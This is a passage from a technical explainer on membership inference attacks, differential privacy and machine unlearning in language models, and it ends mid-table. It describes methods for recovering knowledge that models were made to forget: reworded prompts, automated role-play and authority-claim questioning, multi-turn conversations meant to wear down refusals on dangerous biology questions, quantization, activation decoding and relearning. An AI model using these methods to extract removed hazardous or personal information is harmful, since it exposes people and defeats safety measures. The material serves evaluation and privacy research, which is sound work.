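Λ = p(loss | trained with the record) / p(loss | trained without it)

Suppose the reference models have an average loss of 1.9 with Bob's record and 2.2 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target's loss is 2.0, that loss is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely if the clinic trained on Bob's record as if it didn't. This is weak evidence when few candidates are members. If only one in 100 is, it raises the chance that Bob is a member from 1% to about 4%.

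### Averages that hide exposed people

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that an attack flags as members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags as members. A stricter threshold lowers both. Many papers summarise an attack's performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUC (the area under the curve of TPR against FPR). The AUC equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

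Average measures such as accuracy and AUC can hide a serious leak. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks that are both 50.05% accurate. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the second has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. In a database of 100,000 patients, the first attack exposes 100 people, while the second reveals little about anyone. The first attack's AUC is only about 0.5005, but at a false-positive rate of one in a million it still identifies 0.1% of members, a thousand times the rate from random guessing.

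An attack can also have good average accuracy without reliably identifying any members. When Carlini and colleagues ran the simple loss attack on an image classifier, it was right 60% of the time, mainly because it could recognise non-members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack was most confident were members, it was right only 48% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no members. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. By that measure, their own attack was about ten times as powerful as earlier ones.

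### Attacks that didn't need the model

Training many reference language models takes a lot of computation, so researchers looked for attacks that need only the target model. Several papers in 2023 and 2024 reported that such attacks worked well. To measure success, researchers needed texts known to be in the training data (members) and texts known not to be (non-members), but developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers used dates instead. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, counts Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members.

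Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, tested whether the dates alone could explain the results. They trained a classifier that counts common words in each text and never sees the language model. Its AUC matched or beat those of the published attacks:

| Benchmark | Published attack | Word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| BookMIA (copyrighted books) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
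| Project Gutenberg books | 0.86 | 0.997 |
| arXiv papers | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On WikiMIA, the most useful words were years such as 2014 and 2023. The attacks in the last two rows come from earlier work by Meeus himself and others. For the Project Gutenberg books, they had tried to avoid the problem by choosing members and non-members with similar original publication dates. The classifier still worked because the standard text at the start and end of the e-books had changed over time. Removing the first and last tenth of each book lowered its AUC only to 0.89.

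These attacks may have detected some memorisation, but the benchmarks can't show how much. When Meeus and colleagues used a random split of members and non-members, the word-count classifier and the attacks all did about as badly as guessing. By then, at least ten new attacks and a test of unlearning had relied on the flawed kind of benchmark.

Cleaning up a random split can bring the flaw back. Web text contains many near-copies, so one team removed non-members that overlapped with the training data, but the non-members that remained were unusual text. For code from GitHub, strict filtering raised the word-count classifier's AUC from 0.51 to 0.86.

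Wang and colleagues found a cleaner method in June 2026. Some developers publish intermediate versions of a model along with the random order of its training data. For a version from partway through training, the text already used is a set of members, and the text not yet used is a matching set of non-members. On this test, classifiers without access to the model had an AUC of about 0.5, which is chance level. None of six published attacks did significantly better on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but the standard error was about 0.013, so the test could easily have missed an AUC of 0.52.

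*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reported a somewhat stronger signal in October. The researchers matched texts from the training data with texts from outside it on vocabulary and, where possible, on quality and date, then ran 18 attacks on models of up to 32 billion parameters. The best average AUC was 0.68, which two attacks reached. One of them divides a text's loss by its compressed file size. That attack did much better on data from the middle stage of training (0.78), which included curated maths problems, than on data from the first stage (0.59). When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups of texts, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, more than twice the margin by which the best attacks beat guessing.

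### Four thousand reference models

The weak results could mean that language models reveal little about membership or that the attacks were poor. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running the likelihood-ratio attack with more than 4,000 reference models. They trained these models, which had 10 million to about 1 billion parameters, on random halves of web text collections, the largest of which held 100 million examples. Because the halves were random, members and non-members didn't differ systematically in date or topic.

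With 128 reference models per attack and each target model trained on its data once, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, which is clearly better than chance. It didn't rise or fall steadily with model size. It was highest for a model with 85 million parameters, and was 0.553 for the largest model. More reference models would probably not have helped much, since doubling them to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2% in a preliminary test.

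Training on the same data more than once made the attack more successful. For a model with 44 million parameters, training on half the data twice instead of all of it once raised the attack's AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. For a larger model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. A clinic that trains a model repeatedly on a few thousand records therefore takes a greater risk than the single-pass results suggest.

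For many individual texts in the training data, the attack had close to a 50% chance of correctly flagging them, and the result could change if the developer retrained the target model with a different random order. The final version of the paper, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, describes many decisions as "statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip". An auditor's positive result for one document may therefore mainly reflect the randomness of one training run.

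Of the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. Picking 1,000 at random would have found about 500, since half of all candidates were in the training data. As with re-identification, a much larger share of the texts the attack picked would be false positives if training texts were rare among the candidates.

Hayes and colleagues then tried to extract the 713 texts from the model. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50. Even for the easiest text, an attacker would have needed over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A claim that training text cannot be extracted from a model can therefore still hold when an attacker can tell which texts were in the training data.

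### Inserting documents by coin flip

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) measured how a single document affects a model trained with its developer's own recipe. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and training order of its OLMo 2 models. The researchers reran the second training stage of the 1-billion-parameter model, a stage that covers 50 billion tokens. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched mainly on source, length and how well an earlier version of the model predicted them. A coin flip decided which document of each pair went into the training data. The institute's released model served as a near-perfect control, because it was trained on the same data in the same order apart from the substitutions.

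Across 4,832 pairs of new documents, inserting one document from each pair into the training data once raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2.2% on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so even one insertion has a detectable effect. But documents also varied widely for other reasons, and the attack was much less reliable when it judged a document without its partner. With the released model as reference, the AUC was 0.767, and the attack identified 3.8% of members at an FPR of 1%. At that threshold, if one candidate in 500 were a member, more than 99% of the documents flagged as members would be non-members.

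No real attacker has such a good reference model. The results with weaker ones show how much the outcome depends on the attacker's resources:

| Reference model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Identical run without the documents | 0.767 |
| Another run on the same data in a different order | 0.745 |
| Public version from before this training stage | 0.603 |
| None (best of several attacks) | 0.566 |

Here too, the average understated how exposed some documents were. With a separate threshold for each kind of document, the attack caught 52% of posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. It also caught more of the papers that were repeated in the training data. At an FPR of 1%, it caught 6% of papers that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. The figures for repeated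 papers are rough because each comes from only about 100 pairs.

It is much easier to tell whether a developer trained on a whole collection than on a single record. With the best reference model, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting training at the usual 5% significance level. With the public earlier version, it took 87 pairs. A publisher with thousands of articles may therefore be able to prove training when a single author cannot, but it needs comparable articles that the developer certainly did not use. Without that comparison, an author could easily mistake the effect of training on other papers in her field for evidence of training on hers. In this experiment, scientific papers that nobody had inserted into the training data also became about 4% more probable per token, probably because the model was trained on so many other papers. Insertion added only 2.3%.

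### Reading a failed attack

An attack may fail because it is weak. A better-equipped attack on the rerun OLMo model showed that the documents had left a trace, but someone who tested the same model with a standard attack and no reference model could have obtained an AUC of 0.52 and concluded that they had left almost none.

Newer attacks keep detecting more training data. JetBrains' *Our Research on Membership Inference Attacks and Preventing Privacy Leaks* describes one for fine-tuned models, which are easier targets because developers often train them several times on a small dataset. The attack compares the model before and after fine-tuning, but only at tokens the fine-tuned model fails to predict. If fine-tuning raised the probability of the right token even there, the text was probably in the fine-tuning data. The company reports up to nine times as many detections as common attacks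 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It also cites an adaptation of the likelihood-ratio attack that treats each token's loss separately and found up to 87.5 times as much memorisation. Hayes and colleagues present their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could achieve, so a better attack could still exceed them.

Reported improvements in attacks also need scrutiny. Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* reports that a new attack raised the true positive rate on scientific papers from 20% to 32% at a false positive rate of 1%. Brave tested the attack on MIMIR, a benchmark that filters out non-members overlapping with the training data. Meeus and colleagues' word-count classifier reached an AUC of 0.73 on scientific papers in the strictly filtered version of MIMIR, compared with 0.50 in the mildly filtered version. In its post, Brave doesn't specify which version it used.

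An auditor must also choose a threshold, usually without knowing any records that were in the training data. In *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2025) ran up to 5,760 experiments per attack and found that the best threshold changed with the model's size and the type of text. A threshold that works on an open model may therefore be wrong for the model being audited.

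Even a perfect attack would not show that a model lacks a fact. If a developer leaves one newspaper article out of the training data, a perfect attack will correctly classify it as a non-member, but the model may have learned the same story from other articles. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a lightly reworded member may preserve sensitive information while no longer matching the training text. A text that was never in the data can also overlap heavily with texts that were. Meeus and colleagues cite *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) as finding that, in one random split of Wikipedia articles, an average of 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in non-members also appeared in the training data.

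### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how well any membership attack can do, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It is a property of the training procedure. A procedure M has it, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome only by a limited factor, plus a tiny allowance δ. (Certified removal, a guarantee about deleting a record after training, uses a similar inequality.)

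The limit on attacks follows directly. Let D be the clinic's data with Bob's record and D′ the same data without it, and let S contain every model for which the attack would call Bob a member. The probability on the left is then the attack's TPR and the one on the right is its FPR, so

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

*That which we call private* (2019) uses this result to bound an attacker's advantage. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) says that the protection of differential privacy holds whatever else the attacker knows. A hospital that relies on it doesn't have to guess what other data might appear online in ten years, as it would have to with anonymised records.

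How much protection the guarantee gives depends on ε. When δ is zero, a second inequality also applies, which *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) gives as

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR)

At an FPR of 0.1%, the stricter of the two inequalities gives these limits:

| ε | Highest possible TPR |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

With ε = 1, an attacker can do at most 2.7 times as well as by guessing. With ε = 8, the factor is 2,981. The first inequality then allows a TPR of 298%, which is no limit, and the second allows 99.97%. A model trained with ε = 8 may still resist every known attack, but the evidence for that comes from failed attacks, not from the proof. A company's claim that it trained a model "with differential privacy" therefore means little without the value of ε.

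Developers usually obtain a differential privacy guarantee by limiting how much each record can influence an update to the weights and then adding random noise. In September 2025, Google released a language model with 1 billion parameters trained this way from the start. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* reports an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this limits an attack's true positive rate to about 0.74%. In their announcement, also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the noise makes training less stable.

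Testers can check such a guarantee by using the inequality to calculate the smallest ε consistent with an attack's results. If an attack has a TPR of 10% at an FPR of 0.1% and δ is negligible, then ε must be at least ln(10 / 0.1), or about 4.6. If the developer claimed ε = 1, either the training software has a bug or the tester made a mistake. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes this kind of audit as giving a lower bound on ε, so an attack that finds nothing can't confirm that ε is small.

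Audits can also repeat WikiMIA's mistake of comparing training records with non-training records from a different period. The guarantee is about models trained with and without the same record, so it doesn't limit how well someone can tell old Wikipedia articles from new ones. The word-count classifier would score 0.99 on WikiMIA even if the model's privacy were perfect, and a careless auditor would report that score as a violation.

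### One record, many mentions

Google's guarantee covers one training sequence (a stretch of text), but a person may appear in many. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) explains that a guarantee for single records protects people less the more records they contribute. When δ is zero, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for a group of k records. If someone's diagnosis appears in four of the training sequences of a model trained with ε = 2, their guarantee is therefore only ε = 8, which barely limits an attack's true positive rate at an FPR of 0.1%.

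A developer can avoid this by treating everything from one user as a single unit. The guarantee then covers all the messages a patient wrote, but the developer has to know which messages came from each user to limit that user's influence.

The guarantee still doesn't cover what other people wrote about her. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) points out that private information can be spread across many people's data and can concern someone who contributed none. If twenty friends discuss her illness in their messages, each friend's messages form a separate unit. The guarantee can hold for each friend while the model learns her diagnosis from all twenty.

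## Questioning a model about what it was made to forget

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material. A developer might try it because someone wants their personal data deleted, a publisher objects to the use of its books, or the model can give instructions for making something dangerous. The forget set is the material the model should lose, and the retain set is material it should keep. Training a new model without the forget set is expensive, so most developers alter the existing weights and then question the model to check whether this worked.

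### Four unlearning methods

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable. Gradient ascent does the opposite to the forget set. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers question x with y, gradient ascent minimises the average of

log π(y|x)

over the forget set. A logarithm has no lower limit, so the method keeps pushing even when the answer has become vanishingly unlikely, and it damages the rest of the model. When Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, applied it to three models, all three scored zero for general usefulness.

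Gradient difference adds a term that keeps the retain set probable. It minimises

(average of log π(y|x) over the forget set) − λ × (average of log π(y|x) over the retain set)

where λ sets the balance between forgetting and keeping.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a method, usually called NPO, that prevents the collapse in another way. Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. NPO minimises the average of

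(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

The NPO loss can't fall below zero, and β controls how soon its gradient shrinks as an answer becomes less likely. With β = 1, the gradient is 2r/(1 + r) times as large as it would be under gradient ascent, where r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. The two gradients are equal at the start, when r is 1, but NPO's is only about 2% as large once the answer has become a hundred times less likely. A simplified version, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model. Developers often add a retain term to both.

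Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a method that disturbs the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) minimises the average of

‖h(x_f) − cu‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h denotes a chosen layer's activations in the model being modified, and h₀ denotes the same layer's activations in the original model. The first term pushes the activations for a forget text x_f towards a random direction u, scaled by c, so that later layers receive little usable information. The second term keeps the activations for a retain text x_r close to their original values, and α sets its weight.

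### What the benchmarks count as forgetting

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. A tester fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. No other text mentions these people, so the tester can make a clean control by fine-tuning the same starting model on the remaining authors only. For each question about a forgotten author, the tester calculates the truth ratio:

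R = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of the right answer, reworded

(Both probabilities are adjusted for length.) TOFU counts the authors as forgotten if the unlearned model's truth ratios look like the control's.

*MUSE* (2024) uses BBC news stories and the Harry Potter books. It tests whether the model can continue a passage word for word or answer questions about the text, and whether a membership test can detect that the text was in its training data. GPT-4 wrote the questions, with instructions to make them unanswerable from common knowledge.

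WMDP, a benchmark from Li and colleagues, uses 3,668 four-option questions to stand in for dangerous knowledge. *TULIP* (2026) lists 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. By this standard, a model has forgotten if it scores close to the 25% expected from guessing while still doing well on a general knowledge test. But a score near 25% can also come from damage to the model, as *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) found with a model that had undergone the unlearning method NPO. The model scored 26% on the biology questions. When "Sorry, I don't know the answer" was added as a fifth option, the model chose it more than 90% of the time, but when asked to answer in its own words, it produced gibberish.

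### A pass mark that rewards small samples

TOFU compares the two sets of truth ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every value of the ratio, the test calculates the share of each model's ratios below it. D is the largest gap between the two shares. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. Lizzo and Heck count a model as having forgotten if p is above 0.1.

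A high p-value only means that the test didn't find a clear difference, which may be because it had too little data. With n questions per model, and unless the gap is very small,

p ≈ 2e^(−nD²)

Suppose the unlearned model and the control differ by 20 percentage points. The result then depends on how many authors the tester chose:

| Forgotten authors | Questions | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.40 | Pass |
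| 10 | 200 | 0.0007 | Fail |
| 20 | 400 | 0.0000002 | Fail |

With 40 questions, a model can pass with a gap of up to 27 points. With 400, the limit is about 9.

Something similar happened in the tests in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026). One of the methods tested, SPUL, adds a trained prefix to every question and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can't have removed anything from them. Its p-value was 0.266 for 2 authors, 0.006 for 10 and about 0.001 for 20. By the formula above, these correspond to gaps of roughly 22, 17 and 14 points, so SPUL passed with the largest gap and failed with the smallest.

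A low p-value doesn't prove that a model has retained the information, because the test can also detect damage to the model. After gradient ascent ruined Lizzo and Heck's Llama 3 model, its p-value was about 10⁻²², even lower than the 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ it had before unlearning.

The result also depends on the wording of the right answer. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model forget two authors using gradient ascent. Its TOFU score improved greatly, but not enough to pass. In their examples, the model still gave the original answers word for word. TOFU scores a reworded version of the right answer, and when Cho and colleagues scored the original wording instead, the result was far worse.

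### Rewording the question

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tested whether a small change to a question would bring an answer back. They deleted each word of the question in turn to find the words whose removal most lowered the original model's probability of giving the right answer. They then asked the unlearned model the same question, with an added sentence telling it to concentrate on some of those words. Across three models and six unlearning methods, this recovered an average of 51% of the forgotten answers about news stories, 31% about the Harry Potter books and 54% on WMDP's biology questions.

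The attack was easier than a real one because the researchers used the original model to find the important words. They also tried different selections of words for each question, and extra tries make a lucky guess more likely. With three independent tries at a four-option question, random guessing would be right at least once 58% of the time, so the WMDP figure means little without a clean control. Luck probably explains less of the results on the news and book questions, which have no options to choose from.

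Questions can also describe a person without naming them. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, tried to make a Llama model forget real people, then asked about them through aliases, descriptions, relationships and multi-turn conversations. The original model revealed the person in 63.9% of cases. Four existing unlearning methods left the rate between 54% and 75%, and three of them raised it. The researchers' own method, which weakens the pattern of activations associated with each person, cut the rate to 20.2%. They explicitly do not claim that it guarantees deletion.

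### A pass in English and a fail in Hindi

Lizzo and Heck unlearned 20 fictional authors from the TOFU benchmark in one language and asked about them in another, using translated versions of the benchmark. Bilingual reviewers checked 400 examples in each language and approved 96.5% of those in native-script Hindi and 94.25% of those in Hindi written with Latin letters. Lizzo and Heck's unlearning method estimates which part of the weights holds the targeted facts, keeps what related facts share, and subtracts the rest. It was the only one of the seven methods they compared in English that passed.

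These are the p-values for Llama 3, where anything above 0.1 is a pass:

| Language of the questions | Before unlearning | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.257 | 0.002 |
| Spanish | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.197 | 0.00004 |
| Italian | 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.249 | 0.0000009 |
| Hindi (Latin letters) | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 0.174 | 0.090 |
| Hindi (native script) | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.040 | 0.154 |

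After unlearning in English, the model passed in every language except native-script Hindi. Another model, Aya 23, also passed in English (0.315) and failed in native-script Hindi (0.040). Unlearning in Hindi transferred much less well to other languages, and Llama 3 then passed only in native-script Hindi. Lizzo and Heck found a likely reason in the weights, which seem to store the facts in a part shared by all the languages and smaller parts specific to each language. Removing the shared part caused forgetting in every language, while removing a language-specific part mainly affected that language.

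The Hindi failure was narrow, though, and most of the effect of unlearning in English carried over. By the same formula as before, the gap fell from about 29 points to 7 for English questions and from about 31 to 10 for native-script Hindi ones, against a limit of about 9. The model's usefulness in native-script Hindi also fell by nearly a third, compared with 3% in English, so some of the remaining gap may come from damage to the model. Unlearning in Hindi provides stronger evidence of incomplete forgetting, because the gap for Italian questions only fell from 31 points to about 19.

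Gupta and colleagues tested translation more directly, by counting the answers that gave facts away. They unlearned two authors in English with four methods and asked 40 questions in seven other languages. Only 33 of 1,116 answers (3%) leaked. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Hindi, Arabic and Japanese. But they counted an answer as a leak if it shared enough words with the reference answer. A correct answer in Hindi script shares almost no words with an English reference, so the zeros may be an artefact of the scoring unless the answers or references were translated first. Neither experiment shows how easily a Hindi speaker could get the facts.

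### Asking the same question many times

A chatbot normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Most benchmarks always take the most probable token instead, which hides any answer that the model would give only occasionally. If an answer has probability p on each try and the tries are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in k tries is

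1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, the chance over 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Over 500 tries it is over 99%.

Reisizadeh and colleagues turned this into a measure called leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. They generated 200 answers to each TOFU question, and another model judged whether each one implied the right answer. The sampling settings matter a great deal. Repeating the questions made little difference when the researchers restricted the model to its most probable tokens, but with no such restriction they got these results:

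| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 29% | 72% | 89% |
| After gradient difference | 26% | 65% | 84% |
| After NPO | 21% | 56% | 75% |
| Clean control | 17% | 45% | 62% |

The 75% for NPO overstates how badly it failed, because the control scored 62% without ever seeing the authors. The control presumably reached that score through lucky guesses and mistakes by the judging model, both of which accumulate over 128 answers. NPO's excess over the control is 12 points, down from 26 before unlearning, so by this measure NPO eliminated a little over half of the excess.

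Scoring far below the control can also be a problem. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a method that repeatedly samples the model, collects any answers that leak and trains the model against them. A model trained this way scored only 4% over 128 answers. If it gives vague answers to everything, that reveals nothing, but if it avoids the right answer in particular, its weights must still depend on that answer, and an attacker could look for what the model never mentions.

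Leak@k also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. The tester has the correct answers, but an attacker who asks 100 times may get one correct birthplace among 99 wrong ones, with no way to tell which is right. This matters less for something the attacker can check, such as a password.

### Letting another model write the questions

Gupta and colleagues also automated the search for revealing questions. One model wrote a question, a second scored the unlearned model's answer from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed, and the first revised the question if it hadn't worked. They tried eight styles of question, including role play, claims of authority, hypotheticals and unfinished sentences. An answer scoring above 0.2 counted as a success. On the two forgotten authors, the attack succeeded on 73% to 84% of questions, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% before unlearning.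 All four methods had passed TOFU's test, with p-values from 0.765 to 0.999.

These rates probably overstate what the models remembered. A person who checked ten answers agreed with the automatic judge on seven, and two of the three errors were wrong answers that the judge had counted as leaks. The rates are compared only with those of the model before unlearning, so they don't show how often a model never trained on the authors would succeed. In Gupta and colleagues' main example, the model correctly said that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which could be guessed from the name.

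Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, attacked models that had unlearned WMDP's biology questions. They put related text or sample questions before each question, used an automatic search that needs access to the weights, and held longer conversations designed to gradually overcome refusals. They reported the most successful attack against each unlearning method. Llama 3 scored 69% before unlearning. Its scores on the standard benchmark were almost the same after SimNPO (26%) and RMU (25%), but under attack they rose to 60% and 28% respectively.

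RMU's resistance came with damage to the model's other knowledge. Diamant and colleagues also wrote 100 safe biology questions on neighbouring topics. The original model answered all of them correctly, but after RMU it answered only 26% correctly. RMU also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 60% to 40%. It did less damage to a different model, Zephyr, but still reduced its score on the safe questions from 98% to 47%. A developer might accept this much damage to remove weapons knowledge, but RMU would be a poor way to remove information about one person.

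### Reading the layers beneath the answer

Someone with a copy of the weights can also examine the activations inside the model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can hold information in its activations without revealing any of it in its answers. The last layer turns a list of activations a into a score for every possible token by computing Wa + b, where W and b are weights. Only the differences between scores affect the answer. If moving the activations in some direction raises every score by the same amount, the answer stays the same, however much information the activations carry along that direction.

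The proof shows that this is possible, so the researchers tested whether it happens. They left each unlearned model unchanged and trained a separate decoder for each layer to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's activations. They trained the decoders on 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%. After NPO, a model's own output reproduced almost nothing of MUSE's news articles, scoring 0.3 out of 100 compared with 56.3 before unlearning, but decoders recovered substantial amounts of text from several layers. In one example, the model answered 2004, while a decoder on an earlier layer gave the correct year, 2005.

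Earlier tests of RMU found little, but they used a simpler decoder that only chose among the four options. The new decoders recovered much more, so the earlier result partly reflected a weak test. But a trained decoder can also supply information of its own. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, and a decoder that has learned the answers to 16 of them may be able to infer some of the others. Years are also fairly easy to guess. Running the same decoders on a model that never learned the information would show how much they recover without it, but the researchers mainly compare the decoders' results with the original model and with each model's own output.

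Mahmood and colleagues used a simpler check that needs no decoder. They added up the probability that a model assigned, at the start of its answers, to words associated with a forgotten person. After unlearning, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model named the person in only 3% of its answers, but assigned the associated words 11 times as much probability as before. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also rarely named the person, but its probability for the associated words had fallen by over 96%. A tester who read only the answers would have seen little difference between the two models.

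### Running a compressed copy

People often compress language models to save memory. Compression to 4 bits (a kind of quantization) rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 values. Unlearning usually changes each weight very little, so rounding can undo it. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both round to 0.3. When this happens to enough weights, the compressed copy behaves much like a compressed copy of the model before unlearning.

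*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that, on *MUSE*'s tests, models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge after unlearning, and 83% after they were then compressed to 4 bits. Gradient ascent alone ruined the model, which is the only reason its unlearning seemed to survive compression.

Other methods vary widely in how well their forgetting survives compression. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), compression raised one of SimNPO's forget scores from 0 to 71, while RMU's scores fell, although RMU had forgotten less than SimNPO on that score before compression. *KUDA* (2026) describes a method whose forgetting mostly survived compression to 8 and 4 bits, but the 4-bit copies lost some general ability. Compression doesn't defeat every unlearning method, but it is an easy test that needs no special questions, and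 a developer should run it on every version that people will use.

### What a fixed benchmark can support

Lizzo and Heck consider the objection that wider testing is expensive and a fixed benchmark is good enough in practice. They reply that passing a fixed benchmark supports only the claim that the model succeeds on that benchmark. This narrower claim can still be worth making. For example, a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers may want to say that the chatbot no longer gives out someone's details when customers ask ordinary questions. An automated search for revealing questions doesn't refute that claim, because ordinary customers don't run such searches.

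Ordinary use is broader than most benchmarks. If a company's chatbot has a 1% chance of giving a forgotten answer and 10,000 people ask once each, about 100 of them will see it, without anyone attacking the model. Some customers will also ask in other languages, such as Hindi. The company should test the version, languages and sampling settings that its customers use, and state them in its claim. If it publishes the weights, it can't limit the claim to ordinary questions, because anyone can then read the activations, compress the model or train it further.

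## Retraining an unlearned model to tell hidden knowledge from removed knowledge

In a relearning attack, someone with a copy of an unlearned model trains it further to bring back what the developer tried to remove. This often succeeds after very little training, but success can be hard to interpret. If an attacker trains the model on a list of birthdays and the model then recites them, the training may have uncovered birthdays that were still in the weights, or it may have taught them again.

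Some testers count how many training steps or examples the model needs, assuming that uncovering knowledge takes less training than teaching it. Deeb and Roger object that nobody has a reliable figure for how many steps a model would need if the information were really gone. Fast relearning also doesn't prove that anything was hidden. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) construct a model that holds no information about the answers but can learn them in one training step, because it still has everything else the task needs.

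### Testing with facts that the attacker never saw

To tell hidden knowledge from removed knowledge, Deeb and Roger train the unlearned model on some facts and test it on others. They define a fact as gone only if the mutual information between its answer and the model's weights after unlearning is zero.

A model can fail this standard even if its answers reveal nothing. Rosati and colleagues describe a model with a single weight, which starts at zero. Suppose that training on a secret label, either +1 or −1, moves the weight to +0.1 or −0.1, and that each later step on harmless data shrinks it by 10%. After 100 such steps the weight is about 0.000003 or −0.000003, so the model's output is practically zero either way. But the weight's sign still identifies the label exactly, so the mutual information between the weight and the label is still one full bit.

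Nobody can read off the answers like this in a model with billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger look for them with an attack:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that are independent, meaning that someone who knew all but one of them still couldn't guess the last.
2. Split them at random into two groups, T and V.
3. Make the model unlearn both groups.
4. Train the unlearned model on T.
5. Ask it about V.

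If the facts are independent, training on T can't teach the model V, so any knowledge of V that returns must already have been in the weights. The attack has a good chance of working because the developer used the same procedure on T and V. If that procedure gave the model a general tendency to suppress such facts, training on T may remove the tendency for V as well.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and four sets of multiple-choice questions. The first asks when 20th-century events happened. The second comes from MMLU, a general knowledge test, which Deeb and Roger sorted into ten categories with little in common so that T and V covered different subjects. The third contains 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP, the benchmark on dangerous knowledge. They left out the rest because many of them might overlap. The fourth asks for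 the randomly chosen birth years of their invented people, which they had to teach the model by fine-tuning. Each test used 628 facts for T and 157 for V.

Deeb and Roger tried gradient difference, RMU (which disturbs the model's internal activations) and training on wrong answers, at strengths that lowered accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Retraining on T then brought accuracy on V back close to its original level for everything the model had learned in pretraining, its initial training on a large collection of text. The unlearned models scored at least 88% as high as the original model did after the same retraining. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining recovered much of the knowledge about 20th-century events.

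### Reading the recovery rate

The 88% is a plain ratio of two scores, which makes recovery look more complete than it was. Suppose three models get these scores on V, in four-option questions, after retraining on T:

| Model | Score on V |
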